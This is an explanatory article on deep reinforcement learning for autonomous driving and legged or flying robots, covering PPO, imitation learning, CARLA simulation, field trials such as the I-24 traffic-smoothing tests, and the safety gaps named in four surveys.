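# Deep reinforcement learning for autonomous driving and robot control: safety and reliability gaps

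## Deep reinforcement learning and its place in a driving system

Reinforcement learning is a form of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, improves its behaviour by trial and error. After each action the agent receives a number, called the reward, and training shifts its behaviour towards actions that bring more reward in the long run. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network holds what the agent has learned, so the input can be a camera image or a long list of measurements. The method suits cars and robots because they act in sequence. Braking now changes where the car will be a second later, and therefore what its sensors will register. The survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Kiran, Sobh and colleagues, 2020) gives this feedback as one reason why supervised learning, which fits a network to labelled examples, does not cover the whole driving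 task.

A small example helps with the vocabulary. A car travels at 50 km/h along a straight lane, and a broken-down van stands 70 metres ahead. Ten times a second the agent chooses how hard to brake or accelerate, and it should stop before the van. (The figures are invented for illustration.)

### The decision problem

The standard mathematical description of such a task is the Markov decision process. It has five parts:

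- A set of states. Here a state is the distance to the van and the speed of the car.
- A set of actions. Here an action is one number between −1 (full brake) and 1 (full throttle).
- A transition function, which gives the probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. Here it stands for the physics of brakes, tyres and road.
- A reward function. Here the agent earns one point for each metre of progress and loses 100 points if it hits the van. The attempt, or episode, ends when the car stands still or collides.
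- A discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which sets how much later rewards count.

"Markov" refers to an assumption: the next state depends only on the present state and action, and the earlier history adds nothing.

Real driving rewards have more terms. Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues (2017), in *CARLA*, which introduced the driving simulator of that name, rewarded speed and progress towards the goal, and subtracted points for collision damage and for overlap with the sidewalk or the opposite lane. Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon (2025), in *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed around 100 papers that used CARLA and found that collision penalties, speed terms and penalties for straying from the lane centre were among the most common terms. People choose the terms and their weights by hand, and the resulting reward can misrepresent safe driving.

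A policy, usually written π, maps each state to an action or to a probability for each action. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return, where the return from time *t* to the end of the episode at time *T* is the discounted sum of rewards:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma\, r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots = \sum_{k=0}^{T-t} \gamma^k\, r_{t+k}$$

A lower discount factor γ makes the agent give less weight to later events. In the van example, the collision is about five seconds, or 50 decisions, away at 50 km/h. With γ = 0.99, the 100-point penalty counts as about 60 points at the first decision. With γ = 0.9, it counts as roughly half a point, less than the 1.4 points the car earns for a tenth of a second of travel.

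The value function V(s) is the expected return if the agent starts in state *s* and follows its policy from then on. The action-value function Q(s, a), or Q-function, is the expected return if the agent first takes action *a* in state *s* and then follows the policy. A state in which the car is 15 metres from the van at 50 km/h has a low value under almost any policy, because the car needs about 16 metres to stop even if it brakes at a firm 6 m/s².

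In practice the agent rarely has the true state and must act on observations. If these leave out something relevant, the task is a partially observable Markov decision process. For example, a single camera frame can show a van but not how fast the car is closing on it. A common fix is to give the network several recent frames at once. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) used the last four frames of a video game, and several of the CARLA drivers that Delavari and colleagues describe do the same. Stacking frames lets the network infer motion, but it does not reveal a pedestrian who has been standing behind the van the whole time.

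### How the agent learns

A value-based method learns the Q-function and chooses the action with the highest Q-value in each state. The deep Q-network of Mnih and colleagues does this with a neural network that has one output per action. It is trained using the Bellman equation, which defines the value of an action as the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. Suppose the network estimates the value of coasting at 12 points when the van is close. The car coasts, earns 1.4 points, and the network's best estimate for the new state is 5. The target is then 1.4 + 0.99 × 5, or about 6.4, and training moves the estimate of 12 towards it. Over many attempts, such updates spread the effect of a collision backwards from the last instant before impact to the moment when braking would still have helped. The algorithm stores past transitions in a replay memory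 and trains on random samples from it, because consecutive moments of driving are too similar to make good training data. It also takes some random actions to discover alternatives; in the Atari experiments, the share of random actions fell from 100% to 10% over the first million frames. Later versions compute the target with a second, slowly updated copy of the network, which makes training more stable. Because the network has one output per action, the continuous steering and pedal controls have to be divided into a finite set of actions. Delavari and colleagues found sets of up to 190 actions, and Kiran and colleagues warn that large steps between actions produce jerky trajectories.

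An actor-critic method trains two things together: an actor, which is the policy itself, and a critic, which estimates the value function. The most familiar example is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced. The agent drives for a while with its current policy. For each action it took, the algorithm estimates the advantage *A*, meaning how much better the outcome was than the critic had predicted, and then makes actions with a positive advantage more probable and the others less so. The difficulty is that several updates on the same batch of driving can change the policy so much that it collapses. PPO therefore tracks the ratio ρ between the new and the old probability of each action and maximises the average of

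$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\ 0.8,\ 1.2)\,A\big)$$

where "clip" holds ρ between the two limits. Say the old policy braked with probability 0.30 in some state, and braking turned out well. Once the new probability reaches 0.36, the ratio is 1.2, and a further increase adds nothing to the objective. If an update has moved the probability the wrong way, the minimum keeps the unclipped term, so the correction stays in force. Surveys sometimes describe this as a penalty on large changes, but strictly it only removes the incentive for them. Schulman and colleagues tested the effect on seven simulated robot tasks, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result 1. With these limits PPO averaged 0.82, and without any clipping or penalty the same method averaged −0.39.

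That clip limits how much the policy changes, not how dangerous an action can be, so a stable PPO policy may still brake too late. PPO also handles continuous steering and pedal control directly, since the actor can output the mean of a normal distribution from which the agent samples its action. Delavari and colleagues call it the dominant algorithm of its kind in driving research, although they list 20 papers under deep Q-networks and 16 under PPO.

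### Copying an expert instead

Imitation learning needs no reward. In its simplest form, behaviour cloning, supervised learning trains a network on recordings of an expert driving, so that it predicts the expert's action from what the expert observed. For *End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning* (2017), human drivers used a physical steering wheel and pedals to drive through simulated streets. They tried to avoid collisions but ignored traffic lights and stop signs, so a network that copied the drivers perfectly would also ignore lights and signs.

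The network has a further weakness in closed loop, when its own actions determine what it observes next. A careful expert starts braking for the van early, so the data contain no example of a car still at full speed 20 metres away. If the copy brakes late once, it reaches such a state, where it has no example to follow and is more likely to err again. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, show that a policy that errs with probability ε in the states the expert visits can make as many as *T*²ε mistakes over *T* steps. For ten seconds of driving at ten decisions a second, with an error rate of one in a thousand, that is up to 10 mistakes, compared with 0.1 if errors did not compound. This is a worst case, and the bound is lower if an expert could recover quickly from the copy's errors. Their remedy, DAgger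 (dataset aggregation), lets the learner drive, asks the expert what the right action would have been in the states the learner reached, and adds the answers to the training data.

Even then, all disagreements with the expert count equally. *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (2014) gives the example of a road along the edge of a cliff, where some errors matter much more than others. A reinforcement learner gets that information from the reward, which reflects consequences. It also trains on the states its own policy produces, including the late-braking ones. But it needs much more experience. Dosovitskiy and colleagues gave their imitation learner about 14 hours of human driving and their reinforcement learner the equivalent of 12 days, and the imitation learner still drove better. Those tests date from 2017 and used an older actor-critic algorithm than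 PPO. In principle, an agent can combine the two approaches by starting from a copied policy and improving it with reinforcement learning.

### Where the policy sits in the vehicle

A conventional self-driving system is a sequence of modules. Perception turns camera, radar and lidar (laser ranging) data into a description of lanes, vehicles and traffic lights. Localisation locates the car on a map, planning chooses a manoeuvre and a trajectory, and control turns the trajectory into steering, throttle and brake commands. A learned policy can replace one module or nearly all of them.

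| Position of the policy | Its output | The stopped van at this level | Left to other software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of manoeuvre | One of a few options, such as follow the lane, wait, change lane | "Wait" or "change lane" | Perception, trajectory, steering and pedals |
| Trajectory planning | Waypoints, a sideways offset or a target speed | A speed that falls to zero before the van | Perception, and a controller that tracks the plan |
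| Low-level control | Steering angle, throttle, brake | Brake pressure every tenth of a second | Perception and the planned route |
| Sensors to steering ("end to end") | The same commands, computed from raw images | One network both detects the van and brakes for it | Often only a route instruction such as "turn left" |

At the upper levels, a conventional feedback controller usually does the last step by comparing the policy's target speed or position with the actual one and correcting the difference. In most of the CARLA studies that Delavari and colleagues reviewed, the policy's output is instead applied directly to the simulated controls.

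Where a learned component sits in the driving system determines what its errors can affect and how easily an engineer can find them. If a manoeuvre policy chooses "wait" too late, an engineer can see the choice, when it was made and the distance it was based on. If an end-to-end network hits a van, its output alone does not show whether it failed to detect the van or detected it and braked badly. A modular design can also fail. In tests by Dosovitskiy and colleagues, the modular car drove well when its perception worked and failed completely when it did not, because the planner and controller had no other source of information.

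In the rest of the van example, the policy is a low-level controller that takes distance and speed as input and outputs brake or throttle.

### Why training happens in simulators

An agent that learns by trial and error has to collide with things to learn to avoid them. A deep Q-network acts entirely at random at the start of training, which would be too dangerous in a real car at 50 km/h. Dosovitskiy and colleagues stopped at 10 million steps because their simulator needed so much computation, and noted that reinforcement learning commonly takes hundreds of millions, which corresponds to months of continuous driving. Most research groups cannot afford a fleet of instrumented cars to collect that much experience, and some situations, such as a child running into the road, are too dangerous to stage.

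Much of this research uses CARLA, an open-source simulator of city driving. A server computes the physics and renders the streets, while a client containing the agent sends steering, throttle and brake commands and receives sensor readings. The researcher sets the weather, lighting, amount of traffic and camera positions. CARLA also provides data that a reward function needs but a real car would struggle to measure, such as the exact position of every vehicle and the fraction of the car that overlaps the opposite lane. When a simulated car hits a pedestrian, the program deletes the pedestrian and soon places a new one elsewhere.

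CARLA's original release had two towns, one for training and one for testing. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (February 2026) used six of CARLA's maps and still described the simulator as a standard platform for reinforcement learning and other methods. The value of training in simulation depends on how realistically the simulator models tyres, cameras and pedestrians. Inaccuracies in these models reduce performance on a real vehicle, a loss known as the simulation-to-reality gap.

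### Safety, reliability and robustness

Safety is the absence of unacceptable risk of harm from the whole system in its intended conditions of use. Reliability is how consistently a training method or a trained policy performs across runs, situations and time. Robustness is how well behaviour holds up when something disturbs the inputs, the dynamics or the other road users.

A driving policy can be reliable and still be unsafe. Suppose a policy brakes for a stationary van at the same point and with the same force on every approach, but always one metre too late. At 6 m/s², it hits the van at about 12 km/h every time. Another policy might stop anywhere between 3 and 20 metres short of the van, with no obvious pattern. Its reliability is poor, but it harms nobody on an otherwise empty road.

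Robustness can only be tested under a disturbance, such as rain. A policy that brakes fully from 19 metres away consistently stops three metres short of the van on dry asphalt, but if rain halves the grip, it hits the van at about 32 km/h. Whether this makes the system unsafe depends on facts outside the policy, such as whether the operator keeps the car off wet roads or whether a separate emergency brake activates. Reliability also applies to training. If an engineer trains the same algorithm ten times from different random starting points and only seven of the resulting policies stop for the van, the method is unreliable even if each of the seven is flawless.

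Training does not directly maximise any of these properties. Under the reward given earlier, a policy that hits the van once in a hundred approaches and otherwise stops half a metre from it has a higher average return than one that always stops five metres away.

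## What learned driving and robot policies have achieved

Several companies sell four-legged robots whose walking controllers come partly from deep reinforcement learning, and a drone trained in a similar way has raced at the level of human champions. Driving is further behind. Learned policies drive fairly well in simulators, and a few have controlled real cars, either on a short private road or on a motorway where they set only the car's speed.

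### A scale from simulator to product

These results are hard to compare, because a policy that works in one laboratory and a policy inside a product can both count as a "real-world success". Tang, Abbatematteo and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, therefore grade each result by the conditions in which its developers tested it:

- Level 0: simulation only.
- Level 1: limited laboratory conditions.
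- Level 2: diverse laboratory conditions.
- Level 3: real operating conditions, but confined ones.
- Level 4: diverse and representative operating conditions.
- Level 5: use in a commercial product.

The grades are rough. Tang and colleagues had only the developers' own reports, many of which describe a single real-world trial, and they acknowledge that this can make their grading subjective. The grades also don't account for task difficulty, so an easy task solved in a product ranks above a hard one solved in a laboratory. Nor do they include failure rates, so a policy that runs in varied real conditions reaches Level 4 regardless of how often someone had to step in. The level is a starting point for assessing safety because it indicates what kind of evidence could exist.

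### Driving in simulation

Much of the driving research is still at Level 0. One of the larger efforts came from researchers at Waymo, the robotaxi company, with colleagues at Google and Berkeley. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, started from more than 100,000 miles of recorded driving in San Francisco. Because such recordings contain few emergencies to copy, Lu and colleagues added a reward to cover those cases. Their training objective has two parts:

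$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t r_t\Big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[\log \pi(a \mid s)\big]$$

The left part is the expected return. The right part, behaviour cloning, is averaged over the data set *D* and grows when the policy gives a higher probability to the action *a* that the recorded driver took in state *s*. The weight λ balances the two. Both parts guide the policy in situations that the recordings cover, but only the reward guides it in other situations.

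Because the policy learns normal driving style by imitation, the reward can be very simple. The car loses points when it comes within one metre of another vehicle, and the penalty rises to one point at contact. It also loses points when it comes within one metre of the road edge, and that penalty rises to two points once the car is a metre off the road. If it passes a parked van with 40 cm to spare, it loses 0.6 points at that step. The main version of the reward has no term for progress, comfort or traffic rules.

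To find difficult cases, Lu and colleagues trained a classifier on human labels to predict whether one of Waymo's internal planners would have a collision or near miss if it drove a ten-second segment again in simulation. They then compared four methods on segments of different difficulty, counting a failure if the car touched something or left the road at any moment in the ten seconds. The figures below are averages over three training runs for policies trained on the most difficult tenth of the data. Lu and colleagues found that this setting worked best overall.

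| Method | Failures, hardest 1% of segments | Failures, hardest 10% | Failures, all segments | Distance covered, relative to the human driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 5.8% | 3.5% | 3.6% | 98% |
| Closed-loop imitation | 4.2% | 2.6% | 2.5% | 97% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 4.3% | 4.1% | 5.6% | 71% |
| Imitation plus reinforcement learning | 2.6% | 2.0% | 2.8% | 88% |

Closed-loop imitation lets the learned policy drive in the simulator during training and corrects it when its driving stops resembling the human's. It was the strongest of the methods compared with the combined method, which failed 38% less often on the hardest segments. This is the paper's main result, and it holds for the cases the reward was designed for. On the full range of driving, closed-loop imitation failed slightly less often than the combined method, although the difference was about as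 large as the spread between training runs. When both methods trained on all the data, the gap was wider, with failure rates of 2.5% for closed-loop imitation and 3.4% for the combined method.

The combined policy also covered 12% less ground than the human drivers had (last column), and a car that covers less ground has fewer chances to hit something. Lu and colleagues found that a small reward for progress recovered much of the distance without a major rise in failures, while a large one made the driving worse. Reinforcement learning alone did badly on both distance and failures. It swerved and accelerated abruptly, and in one example it slowed down in the middle of an intersection and another car hit it from behind.

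The simulator replays recorded traffic, so other vehicles cannot brake or swerve in response to the policy. Lu and colleagues sorted a small sample of failures by cause, 40 for each of the two best methods. In 15 of the combined policy's 40 failures, a replayed vehicle drove into the policy's car because it was no longer where the human driver had been, compared with 6 of 40 for closed-loop imitation. Real drivers would brake and avoid some of these collisions, so the combined policy may be safer than its failure rate suggests. But replayed drivers also never react to the policy in unexpected ways, which biases the failure rate downward. Even at face value, a failure in 2.8% of ten-second segments, or about one every six minutes, is far too frequent for a road vehicle.

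In self-play training, every vehicle in the simulator runs a copy of the policy instead of replaying recorded traffic. Each copy collects its own reward, and the traffic becomes more competent as the policy does. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, 2025) applied this to driving on a large scale with a system called GIGAFlow. *SPACeR* (2025), a later work on the same problem, credits GIGAFlow with showing that self-play can produce robust driving policies. It says the main obstacle to using them on real roads is that policies that maximise reward among copies of themselves can drift away from human behaviour. For example, when two cars meet where the road is wide enough for only one, the copies may settle on the rule that the car heading uphill always goes first. That rule works among the copies but fails when a human driver expects the opposite.

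Researchers have tried two ways to keep self-play policies close to human driving. One adds a small amount of recorded human driving to the training and penalises the policy for departing from it. The other, *SPACeR*, uses a large pre-trained model of human driving to reward actions a person would plausibly take, and reports results competitive with the best imitation methods.

*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) varies both the number of maps used for self-play training and the amount of human driving data. In one set of tests, the surrounding traffic follows the intelligent driver model, a standard formula that sets each car's acceleration from its own speed, the gap ahead and the speed of the car in front. With no human data and 10 maps, the policy had a collision rate of 46.6% and was at fault in nearly all of those collisions. The collision rate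 fell to 10.1% with 1,000 maps and 7.6% with 50,000. The at-fault rate stopped improving earlier. It was 3.2% with 10,000 maps and 3.8% with 50,000, a difference within the margins of error.

Human data helped when maps were scarce. With 100 maps, adding 30 minutes of human driving cut the at-fault collision rate from 28.9% to 16.8%, while adding three hours cut it only to 21.8%. Using 1,000 maps without any human data brought the rate down to 5.8%. Variety of roads seems to matter more than human examples for avoiding collisions, at least at these small scales. A collision rate measured against formula-driven traffic cannot show whether people could predict such a policy's driving.

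Reinforcement learning can also be a late stage in training much larger models. A vision-language-action model, such as those in Nvidia's Alpamayo line, takes in camera images and text and produces a planned path for the car; some models also write out their reasoning. The model usually learns first by imitating recorded drives. In a reinforcement learning stage, it then proposes several paths for the same scene, a simulator or scoring program rates each one, and the update makes the better-rated paths more probable. As in the method of Lu and colleagues, this stage can penalize collisions directly, which imitation does not. The result depends on the scoring program, so if the ratings don't account for red lights, this stage won't train the model to stop at them.

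### Real cars, on a private road and on a motorway

In 2018, a full-size car learned to drive by deep reinforcement learning for the first time, on 250 metres of private road. Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Drive in a Day*, used a Renault Twizy, a 500 kg two-seat electric car, with one forward-facing camera. The policy received the camera image, the speed and the steering angle, and output a steering angle and a target speed. Its reward was forward speed, and an episode ended when the safety driver took over or the car exceeded 10 km/h, so in effect the car learned to travel as far as possible before a person intervened. Between episodes, the driver steered back to the middle of the lane and the onboard computer updated the networks, which took about 25 seconds.

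When a second network compressed the camera image to a short list of numbers, the car learned to follow the lane in 11 training episodes, which took 15 minutes and covered 195.5 metres in total. It then drove the full 250-metre road without an intervention. Without the compression, it needed 35 episodes and 37 minutes, and the driver still had to intervene once. A car that drove straight ahead at constant speed needed 11 interventions on the same road, so the road required some steering.

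This demonstration of fast learning was striking but narrow. Kendall and colleagues report the best result for each method, on the same road where the car had trained, and they had tuned the algorithm's settings in a simulator beforehand. An "undo" function deleted episodes from training if they ended for reasons other than bad driving, commonly because another driver wanted to use the road. The policy therefore learned nothing about other traffic. The trial belongs at Level 1 or perhaps Level 3 on the maturity scale, depending on whether a private road counts as a laboratory.

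The trials that came closest to ordinary traffic had the more modest aim of reducing stop-and-go waves. On a busy motorway, small changes in speed grow as they pass from car to car until drivers stop and start for no visible reason, which wastes fuel. A single car that leaves a larger gap and brakes more gently can absorb part of such a wave. In *From Sim to Real*, Lichtlé, Vinitsky and colleagues (2024) trained a policy to do this and tested it on Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee.

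They first recorded 772 km of driving on that motorway. In their simulator, a lead car replays one of the recordings, the learning car follows it, and simulated human drivers follow behind. The policy receives only the learning car's speed, the speed of the car in front and the gap between them, and it outputs an acceleration between −3 and 1.5 m/s². PPO training rewarded low fuel use and gentle acceleration, and penalised gaps that were too small or too large. Without the gap penalty, the car would save the most fuel by stopping on the motorway. In simulated congestion, the controlled car used 16% less fuel, and the platoon used about 10% less on average.

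Before they could use the policy on the road, Lichtlé and colleagues had to repair a fault that training itself had caused. Since the reward penalised gaps above 120 metres, the policy learned to avoid them, and in the later part of training it never experienced one. It gradually forgot what to do there. At high speed and with more than 150 metres of open road ahead, it began to slow down. On a real motorway such gaps are common, because the car in front may change lanes, and the radar also reports a distance of 250 metres whenever it loses sight of that car in a bend. The repair was a formula that blends the policy's acceleration with a fixed, gentle one:

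$$a = (1-c)\,\pi(s) + c \times 0.75, \qquad c = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(h-120)/10}}$$

where *h* is the gap in metres. At 90 metres *c* is about 0.05, so the policy has almost full control. At 150 metres *c* is about 0.95, and the car speeds up to close the gap whatever the policy proposes.

The researchers added a speed cap and a separate safety controller that lowers the commanded speed as the gap to the car ahead shrinks, down to zero if necessary. They then tested the combined system in stages. It first followed a virtual car in a robotics simulator, and then a real car running the system followed a "ghost" vehicle on the road that existed only in its software. In a further test, a passenger read the policy's speed commands aloud and the driver followed them manually. The policy drove in the morning rush only after a test in light traffic.

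On 6 August 2021 the team ran it three times on the motorway, in four Toyota RAV4s within a group of eleven cars. People drove the other seven, and ordinary traffic cut in and out of the group. The drivers of the controlled cars had instructions to switch the system off whenever they had any doubt about it. All three runs passed without trouble, and the cars' speeds closely matched what the simulator predicted. The trial is good evidence that a small policy inside several layers of conventional software can hold a safe distance on a motorway under supervision. The evidence that it saves fuel there is weak, because the team could not measure the saving on the road and traffic was fairly light that day. Instead, they replayed the recorded traffic in their simulator and estimated an 8% improvement in fuel efficiency for a controlled car, with small gains for the cars behind.

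A simulation study from an overlapping group suggests that the saving depends on how heavy traffic is. In *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues (2024) gave a similar policy some information about congestion further down the road and put it in 8 of 200 simulated cars. With lane changes enabled, fuel efficiency across all 200 cars rose by about 6% in nearly free-flowing traffic and by 15% in heavy stop-and-go traffic, but 5% fewer cars got through in the heavy traffic.

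*Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (2024) describes a later, larger road test with controllers on 100 vehicles, and calls it the largest field test of automated cars for smoothing traffic up to 2023. Tang and colleagues note that hand-set limits constrained the policy's commands here too. These motorway tests fit Level 3. They took place among real drivers, but on a known road and with a policy that could not steer.

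In 2024, Tang and colleagues judged that reinforcement learning for urban driving had not advanced beyond simulation and strictly confined field tests. Robotaxis carry paying passengers, but their safety record belongs to the whole system, including its maps, perception, planner and fallback software, so it cannot be used to infer how engineers trained any one part. A company's research paper also does not prove that its cars run the method described. Lu and colleagues tested a research policy in simulation and treat Waymo's internal planner as separate software.

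### Robots that walk and fly

Four-legged walking is the clearest success. By 2024, ANYbotics, Swiss-Mile and Boston Dynamics had all reported using deep reinforcement learning in part of the control software for their four-legged robots, which puts four-legged walking at Level 5. The robots' uses include industrial inspection, delivery and rescue work. The companies' statements show that the products contain a learned controller, but not how often the robots fall or how much of the work conventional software does.

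According to Tang and colleagues, the most mature of these controllers are built in a similar way. Engineers train the policy entirely in simulation, usually with PPO, and then run it on the robot without further learning. To narrow the gap between simulation and reality, they record how the real motors respond to commands and build that response into the simulator. They also randomly vary the simulated robot's physical properties during training, so that the policy has to cope with a range of bodies that likely includes the real one.

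Rough ground is a further problem because a robot cannot directly sense how slippery or soft the surface is. A common solution is to train two policies. A "teacher" learns to walk using full information about the terrain from the simulator. A "student" then learns to reproduce the teacher's actions from the sensor readings a real robot would have, often with a long history of past readings, from which it can infer that a foot has just slipped. The terrain gets harder as training goes on. Robots trained this way have crossed slippery and deformable ground, climbed stairs and jumped gaps, although the jumping tests were only on flat surfaces.

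Two-legged robots use largely the same techniques but had achieved less by 2024. Published work covered walking indoors and outdoors, stairs, running and jumping, though with fewer demonstrations and in a narrower range of conditions. Companies such as Unitree and Boston Dynamics had shown more advanced skills in videos, but no public technical report had yet shown whether those skills came from reinforcement learning.

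Researchers have used deep reinforcement learning to train a usable controller for a quadrotor, a drone with four propellers, in 18 seconds. Learned policies have been more robust than classical feedback controllers at hovering under disturbance, but carefully designed optimisation-based controllers tend to stay closer to the path when flying through a series of set points.

Learning suits racing for a different reason. A conventional system first plans a path and then tracks it, but the drone may be unable to follow the best planned path at full speed. Reinforcement learning can optimise planning and control together over the whole lap. Kaufmann and colleagues used it to train a drone that raced at the level of human champions, as Tang and colleagues describe. An important step was to measure how the real drone's motion and perception differed from the simulator's, fit a model to those differences,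 and add it to the simulator before further training. The learned policies were still less robust than human pilots and lacked their ability to cope with a changed course, which restricts the conditions in which the policies can fly.

### Why walking matured before driving

The algorithm explains little of the difference. PPO trained both the four-legged robots and the motorway cruise controller, and two-legged robots lag behind four-legged ones although the methods overlap heavily. Tang and colleagues give two reasons for this lag, and both seem relevant to cars. The first is that cheap four-legged robots are widely available, so many groups can test on real hardware and share software. The second is that four legs are more stable, so a small control error makes the robot stumble, whereas it can bring down and damage a two-legged robot or a drone. Researchers have also trained four-legged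 robots to get up after a fall, so they can start the next attempt without help. In the 250-metre trial, a person had to bring the car back after every mistake, even though it was driving at less than 10 km/h with nobody in the way.

Walking and driving also differ in what the simulator has to reproduce. For walking, this is mainly motors, joints and ground. Engineers can measure the motors, and where they are unsure about the ground they can train on a wide range of surfaces. For city driving, the simulator also has to reproduce people, who respond to what the car does. All the driving studies above run into this problem. Lu and colleagues replay traffic that cannot react, and name reactive traffic as future work. Self-play produces traffic that reacts, but not necessarily as people would. Lichtlé and colleagues' motorway policy only had to follow one car, yet they name lane changes by other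 drivers as the main thing missing from their simulator. Randomisation helps less with people than with ground, because engineers can choose a sensible range for the friction of wet grass much more easily than for human responses to an unusual manoeuvre.

The presence of people cannot be the whole explanation. Tang and colleagues also describe a robot with legs and wheels that travelled kilometres through urban areas while avoiding moving obstacles. It shared the street with others, as a car does, but it is lighter and slower than a car and can usually stop when the situation is unclear. Most wheeled robots in commercial use still rely mainly on classical navigation software, even where a collision would do little harm. Tang and colleagues attribute this to the weaker safety, interpretability and generalisation of learned policies. A car has the same weaknesses at much higher speed, so its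 developers must meet a lower failure rate. A delivery robot may still be worth having if it gets stuck once a day, but a car would have to go many years between collisions, and showing that it does takes far more evidence than any of these trials collected.

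## What the surveys examined and the gaps they report

Between 2019 and 2025, four surveys of research on learned driving listed the problems that keep such policies off the road. The lists are similar, and all four include validation, safety guarantees, reward design, generalisation and interaction with other road users. However, the surveys are not independent, because the three earlier ones share many sources and the latest takes much of its list from limitations that other researchers reported in their own work.

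### What each survey covers

*A Survey of Deep Learning Applications to Autonomous Vehicle Control* (Kuutti, Bowden and colleagues, 2019) reviews neural networks that steer, brake or accelerate, whether they learned by reinforcement or by copying human drivers. Its most concrete evidence is in the comparison tables, which record where developers tested each system. Seven of the controllers handled only speed. All seven used some form of reinforcement learning, and one ran on a real vehicle. Another eleven handled both steering and speed. Three of those ran on real vehicles, two of which were small-scale cars, and all three used supervised learning. The survey's list of challenges draws partly on this review and partly on machine learning in general. For example, the evidence on deliberately manipulated inputs comes from image classification.

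Kiran and colleagues focus on reinforcement learning and closely related methods, across tasks from lane keeping to intersections. They pair most challenges with research approaches meant to solve them, so their list partly reflects where such approaches already existed. They also use evidence from outside driving. They begin their discussion of validation with a study of how hard it is to reproduce results on general control benchmarks, and their discussion of the simulation-to-reality gap with a robot arm that grasps objects.

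Zhu and Zhao (2021), in *A Survey of Deep RL and IL for Autonomous Driving Policy Learning*, sorted 64 papers by the part of the driving system that the network replaces. The network replaces control in 34 papers, the choice of manoeuvre in 18, trajectory planning in 6, and several levels at once in 6. The entries in their table add up to 42 papers on reinforcement learning and 22 on imitation learning. In 35 of the 42, the policy received its input from conventional perception software and not from a neural network. Most of these reinforcement learning results therefore concern decisions made from measurements such as the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles, and they provide little evidence of how well a policy works with raw camera images. The challenges they discuss largely follow the outline of their survey, with validation added.

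Delavari and colleagues reviewed roughly 100 papers from the publishers IEEE and ACM, covering only studies in which a single car learns in the CARLA simulator. More than 80% of the papers use model-free methods, which learn a policy or value function directly from experience. Model-based methods also learn to predict how the environment will change, and can use those predictions for planning or practice. Delavari and colleagues identified 95 different evaluation metrics across the papers, and compiled their twelve categories of limitation largely from individual studies.

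None of the four introductions describes a repeatable search, with its databases, search terms and exclusion rules, so it is hard to know what the surveys missed. Kiran and colleagues do plot the number of publications that match certain keywords, but only to show that the field is growing. The 80% figure describes the papers that Delavari and colleagues chose, and the share in the whole field could differ.

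### The gaps side by side

The table shows where each group raises a gap in its discussion of challenges or limitations. "Own heading" means the gap has its own subsection or category.

| Gap | Kuutti and colleagues | Kiran and colleagues | Zhu and Zhao | Delavari and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | Own heading | Own heading | Own heading | Own heading |
| Simulation-to-reality gap | Under validation | Own heading | Under validation | Shares a heading with generalisation |
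| Sample efficiency | Under computation | Own heading | Not listed | Own heading |
| Reward design | Own heading | Own heading | Under task formulation | Own heading |
| Safety guarantees | Own heading | Own heading | Own heading | Own heading |
| Generalisation | Own heading | Briefly, under validation | Under safety | Shares a heading with the simulation-to-reality gap |
| Interaction with others | Under safety | Own heading | Own heading | Shares a heading with scenario realism |
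| Interpretability | Under safety | Not listed | Under safety | Under the performance gap |

If a survey doesn't list a gap, that is only weak evidence that its authors thought the gap unimportant. Zhu and Zhao, for instance, refer readers to other reviews for the technical problems of the learning algorithms, such as sample efficiency.

Interpretability is the only gap that never has its own heading, although Kuutti and colleagues give it a central role. They argue that nobody can test a car in every situation, so confidence in new situations has to come partly from knowing how the network decides, which is impossible if the network is a black box. On this view, solving the safety problem requires interpretability, which may explain why two of the groups place it under safety.

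Validation appears in all four columns, but it refers to a different problem in each. Kuutti and colleagues mean that field tests are expensive, no test programme covers every situation, and data sets have gaps. Kiran and colleagues mean that published results are hard to reproduce, because code and training settings vary and papers often leave out the settings. Zhu and Zhao write that researchers rarely compare a learned driving system with a conventional one and lack a reasonable benchmark for doing so. Delavari and colleagues write that most policies are never tried outside a simulator. A laboratory could address the reproducibility problem by publishing all its code and settings, and still never drive a real car.

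Zhu and Zhao conclude that safety has received more attention than interaction or uncertainty, and call it well studied. Four years later, Delavari and colleagues report that most approaches contain no explicit mechanism for safe learning. The two statements are compatible because all three subjects were neglected, safety less than the others. In Zhu and Zhao's main table, only five of the 64 papers are labelled as work on safety, compared with two on uncertainty and one on interaction, although their text discusses several more. Much of the safety work adds fixed rules to a learned policy, and Zhu and Zhao consider the balance between the rules and the policy unresolved.

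### Why trial and error needs so much experience

A method is sample-efficient if it reaches a given level of performance with little experience. Reinforcement learning usually needs a lot, partly because a reward is only a score for the action the agent took, whereas a label in supervised learning gives the right action. If the car coasts towards the parked van and gets a low return, the agent still has to try braking at various strengths and distances to find out what would have been better.

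The reward can also come late. The penalty for hitting the van comes only at the end of the approach, and it does not identify the decisions that caused the collision. Kuutti and colleagues describe the same difficulty when an agent controls both steering and acceleration. If the car steers off the road, the negative reward also counts against the acceleration it chose at that moment, even if the acceleration was fine. A reward at every step gives the agent more information, but somebody has to design it.

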